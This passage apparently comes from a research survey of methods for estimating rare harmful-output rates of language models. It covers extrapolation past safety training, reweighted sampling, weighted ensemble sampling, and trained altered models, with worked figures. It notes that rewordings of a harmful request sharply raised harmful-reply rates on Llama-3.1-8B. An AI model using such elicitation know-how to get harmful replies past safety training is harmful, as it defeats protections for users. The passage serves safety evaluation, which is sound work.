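| Trained alteration, by Yang and colleagues | None if the altered model can write every failing reply | Forms of failure that the training missed | Training an altered model |

The extrapolation method uses versions of a model from before and after safety training. The difference between their token probabilities shows what the training discouraged. Reichherzer and colleagues reverse that change in steps, going past the earlier version until failures are common. Over part of this range, the logarithm of the failure rate rises in roughly a straight line. They grade one batch of 1,024 replies there and calculate the slope from the token probabilities of the failures in it. Then

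log(target rate) = log(batch rate) − distance × slope

In the main example, 124 of the 1,024 replies (12%) failed at a distance of 5.5 steps from the safety-trained model. With an invented slope of 1.6 per step, the estimated failure rate for the safety-trained model would be 12% × e^(−8.8), or about 0.0018%. Small errors in the slope change this estimate a lot, and a slope 10% steeper would divide it by 2.4.

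Thirty-seven of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The next table compares the method with reweighting after a graded pilot like the one Angell and colleagues use. The errors, bias and spread are factors, so 1 is ideal, and a bias below 1 means the estimates were too low on average.

| | Typical error | Bias | Spread | Graded replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
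| Short expressions, extrapolation | 1.36 | 0.91 | 1.78 | 14,300 |
| Short expressions, reweighting | 1.19 | 0.85 | 1.32 | 56,100 |
| Whole functions, extrapolation | 1.39 | 1.21 | 2.36 | 7,200 |
| Whole functions, reweighting | 1.42 | 0.52 | 4.10 | 20,700 |

Reweighting worked better on short expressions, where failures take a single form. On whole functions, which can fail in several ways, its estimates were sometimes off by a large factor. Extrapolation reduces grading more than computation, because it also needs thousands of ungraded replies to find the straight stretch. On short expressions, the two methods generated 50,200 and 56,100 replies in total. All results come from one model, Qwen3-8B, on short pieces of code.

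Weighted ensemble sampling pauses partway through the replies and sorts the unfinished ones into groups. Suppose 100 unfinished replies each weigh 0.01, and two look as if they may turn harmful. The method replaces these two with 50 copies and keeps 50 of the other 98. Each group's total weight stays the same, so each copy now weighs 0.02/50 = 0.0004, and each of the others weighs 0.98/50 = 0.0196. If five of the copies end in failure and nothing else does, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. These weights are also known, because the procedure sets them. The estimate is unbiased even if the sorting is useless, but bad sorting makes it erratic, because a failure from the group that looked harmless counts 49 times as much as one from the group that looked risky.

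Liu and colleagues tried this on a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about 1.24 times in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per estimate, the best version was as precise as direct sampling with 2.16 times as many samples. With random sorting, the method was only as precise as direct sampling with 0.18 times as many. Even the best version's estimates had a standard deviation larger than the rate of toxic text.

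Their version of Angell and colleagues' method did worse than direct sampling on this prompt. By the same calculation, each of its samples was equivalent to about 0.6 direct samples, far from the tenfold saving reported on other tasks. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the average of their 40 estimates differed from the reference rate by 4%, compared with 35% for the steering method. But the standard errors of these averages are about 25% and 47% of the rate, respectively, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

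Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling and reused the old samples. At the lowest threshold, the steering estimate was 58% too low because the tester had tuned the altered model to the old definition. The weighted ensemble estimates were off by at most 15%.

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events. They trained altered copies of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 to produce a chosen token, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. This training needs no examples of the rare event. They could check estimates as low as one in a billion because adding up next-token probabilities over ordinary outputs gives an accurate reference rate for these events, even if the token never appears.

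For GPT-2 Small and single tokens with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed over 800 times less computing than direct sampling, even counting the training. The training isn't worthwhile for more common events. For a three-word sequence with a probability of 0.26%, the method needed 12 times fewer samples than direct sampling but about 60 times as much computing. For a sequence with a probability of about one in 800,000, it needed 35 times less computing.

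A chosen word is an unusually easy target because its probability can guide the training. For a failure such as an agent deleting important data, the tester would have to invent a signal that rises as the failure gets closer. Yang and colleagues warn that if the signal misses some way of failing, the penalty can't recover it.

### From one prompt to a rate in use

To get a failure rate in deployment from any of these methods for sampling replies, a tester has to weight each prompt's elicitation probability by the prompt's share of use, as with any operational profile. Better sampling of replies improves the estimates of those probabilities, but the shares have to come from evidence about users.

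Small changes in wording can make rare failures much harder to forecast. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with one of the rewordings. If a million people made this request, there would be about 280 harmful replies if one in 1,000 used the risky wording, but only about three if one in 100,000 did. The original wording would add less than one expected harmful reply in either case, so the total depends almost entirely on how many people use the risky wording.

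A developer with logs can sample prompts at their real frequencies and estimate the elicitation probability of each. This removes most of the noise from the replies, but the number of prompts still limits how rare a failure the sample can reveal, as with OpenAI's replayed conversations. Prompt frequencies can also change quickly, because someone who discovers a wording that elicits the failure can send it thousands of times or post it online.
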